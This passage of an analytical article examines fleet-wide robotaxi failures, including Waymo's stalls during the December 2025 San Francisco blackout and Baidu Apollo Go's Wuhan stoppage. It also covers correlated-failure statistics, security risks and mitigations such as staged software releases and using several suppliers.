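None of this matters much nationally yet. Even with 20,000 cars, Waymo would drive only about one in every 3,000 American miles. If all those miles were extra travel, injury crashes would increase by less than 0.01%.

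### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo says it introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new (*Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation created a backlog.

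In a fuller timeline filed with regulators the next month, Waymo (2026) reports no notable trouble when the first traffic signals failed at around noon. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose well above their usual level, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and reopened most of it the next day.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, some of them by cars that were only stuck in traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the other 60 or so, someone had to come and move the car.

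According to KQED, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. A team this small is enough when cars need help at different times, but it can quickly fall behind when they all need help at once. Suppose the staff can answer 70 requests a minute. The wait stays short if 60 arrive each minute, but if 80 arrive, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait more than four minutes.

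The emergency phone line failed as well. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly. SFCTA reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the rulemaking to address, which is hard to accept given the ambulance delay.

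Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. It also says it has improved staffing for major incidents and given its hotline staff more training. Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The state's new rules also require companies to report any incident that immobilises several of their cars at once, and allow regulators to reduce a company's fleet in a particular area.

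Later events give only a partial test of these changes. After the 4 July fireworks, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm on 18 November and paused service at about 11 a.m. that day (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Several cars still caused jams on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

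Taking cars off the road before the storm was better than waiting for them to fail, but companies can't do this before an earthquake, which gives almost no warning. An earthquake could cut power, damage roads and overload phone networks just when the city most needs its ambulances. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

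### The stoppage in Wuhan

The largest known failure in China happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping in the road at 8:57 p.m. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to Caixin Global (2026).

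Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). One passenger's car halted in the middle of a ring road while lorries sped past on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a video in which his calls for help from the car's screen repeatedly cut off. Police reported no injuries, but there were minor collisions. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles running into the backs of stopped cars.

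Police blamed a "system failure", which could mean a fault in the software, a server or the communications network. Caixin Global reports that the suspected failure triggered the cars' safety stops. If so, each car did roughly what its designers would want a single faulty car to do, but a hundred cars stopping together, some on fast roads, created a new danger. A few weeks later Beijing suspended new permits for self-driving cars, according to Gioino. The suspension limits how many cars the next failure can affect, but it doesn't repair the fault.

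### Blocked emergency vehicles

Robotaxis have also obstructed emergency crews when there was no fleet-wide failure. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, told the hearing that firefighters can ask Waymo to move a car remotely. But they can't always get through, and the remote staff sometimes can't move the car. The city's fire and emergency departments want Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" alerts automatically, but Waymo wouldn't commit to this at the hearing.

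If a patient dies because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, the death doesn't appear in any crash rate. Researchers could estimate the harm from ambulance records, but they would also need to know how often human drivers block emergency vehicles.

### Why shared failures don't average out

Robotaxis in one fleet share software, maps, communications networks and remote staff, so one fault, even a small one, can affect many of them. According to the California State Assembly, a rounding error in the software of a Pony.ai test car shut down its driving system in 2021, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. The recall covered only three vehicles, but the same error in a large fleet could have affected thousands.

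Suppose each of 20,000 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day, and the stalls are independent. On average 20 cars stall each day, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a day with more than 40 stalls would be extremely rare. Now suppose instead that the cars stall only because of a shared fault, which has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping all of them on any given day. The average is still 20 stalls a day, but a typical 1,000 days would have 999 with no stalls and one with 20,000. The company would have about a 69% chance of a perfect record over a whole year.

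Most real fleets fall between these extremes. If *N* cars each have a probability *p* of failing and the correlation between any two cars is *ρ*, the variance of the number that fail is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*].

With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation in the example increases from 4.5 to about 63. Adding cars makes the share of the fleet that fails more predictable when failures are independent, but helps little when they are shared. Human drivers have shared failures too, for example on an icy morning, but a software update can give every car that receives it the same new fault overnight.

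Waymo's figures imply that its fleet, at 4 million miles a week, has about 640 fewer injury crashes a year than human drivers would have over the same distance. A failure shared across the fleet once a year would cancel that gain if it caused about one in seven of the cars to injure somebody. For serious injuries the gain is about 42 crashes a year, so one car in 100 would be enough. If the trips replace private driving, miles driven without passengers cut both gains by about half. The serious-injury gain would then be cancelled by a yearly failure in which one car in 200 seriously injured somebody, or by a failure once a decade in which one in 20 did.

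The failures in San Francisco and Wuhan were nowhere near this bad, because the cars stopped. A fault that made them speed up, or brake hard on a freeway, could be much worse.

### The risk of a security breach

An attacker could cause a fleet-wide failure deliberately. In 2023 activists disabled robotaxis in San Francisco one at a time by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Someone who broke into a company's update or command system might be able to disable the whole fleet, and could time the attack for rush hour or an emergency.

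Some safety features also increase this risk. California now requires remote staff to be able to immobilise a car, which helps police and firefighters but could also help an intruder. Remote assistance that only suggests a path, which the car then checks, should give an attacker less control than remote driving.

Since 2018, the state has required the cars to meet industry standards for defence against cyber-attacks. The requirement is evidence of precautions, but it doesn't show that a skilled attacker would fail. Neither does a good crash record, which reflects how the cars behave when nobody is attacking them.

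### Staged releases, safe stops and several suppliers

Companies can limit shared faults by installing new software on a few cars first. Waymo's tests of each new version should catch many faults before the software reaches the road. A staged release should then expose common faults that testing missed, but it is less useful for rare ones. If a fault appears once for every 10,000 days a car drives, a trial with 40 cars would take 250 days on average to reveal it. A staged release also might not have prevented the trouble in San Francisco, where an old precaution failed under conditions Waymo had met only on a smaller scale.

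The evidence that the cars can stop safely is better. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan even though at least 100 cars could not continue, and most of the stalled Waymos in San Francisco eventually drove on. But a car that stops in a traffic lane can still be hit or block an ambulance. Pulling over is safer, and Waymo told its fleet to do this during the power cut before bringing the cars back to its depots in waves. California's new rules require companies to explain how their cars reach a safe stop and what happens if the driving system can't do so. Drills with fire crews, including some with the phone network switched off, would be a stronger test than a written explanation.

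Using several suppliers would keep one company's software fault from stopping every robotaxi in a city. If three companies each ran a third of the cars and their faults were independent, each failure would stop a third as many cars, but failures would happen three times as often. The average number of stalled cars would stay the same, but the worst day would usually be much milder. This argument rests mainly on arithmetic, because Waymo is much larger than its American competitors and few US cities have a balanced mix to study. Rival companies may also depend on the same power grid and mobile networks, so an earthquake could still stop all of a city's robotaxis.
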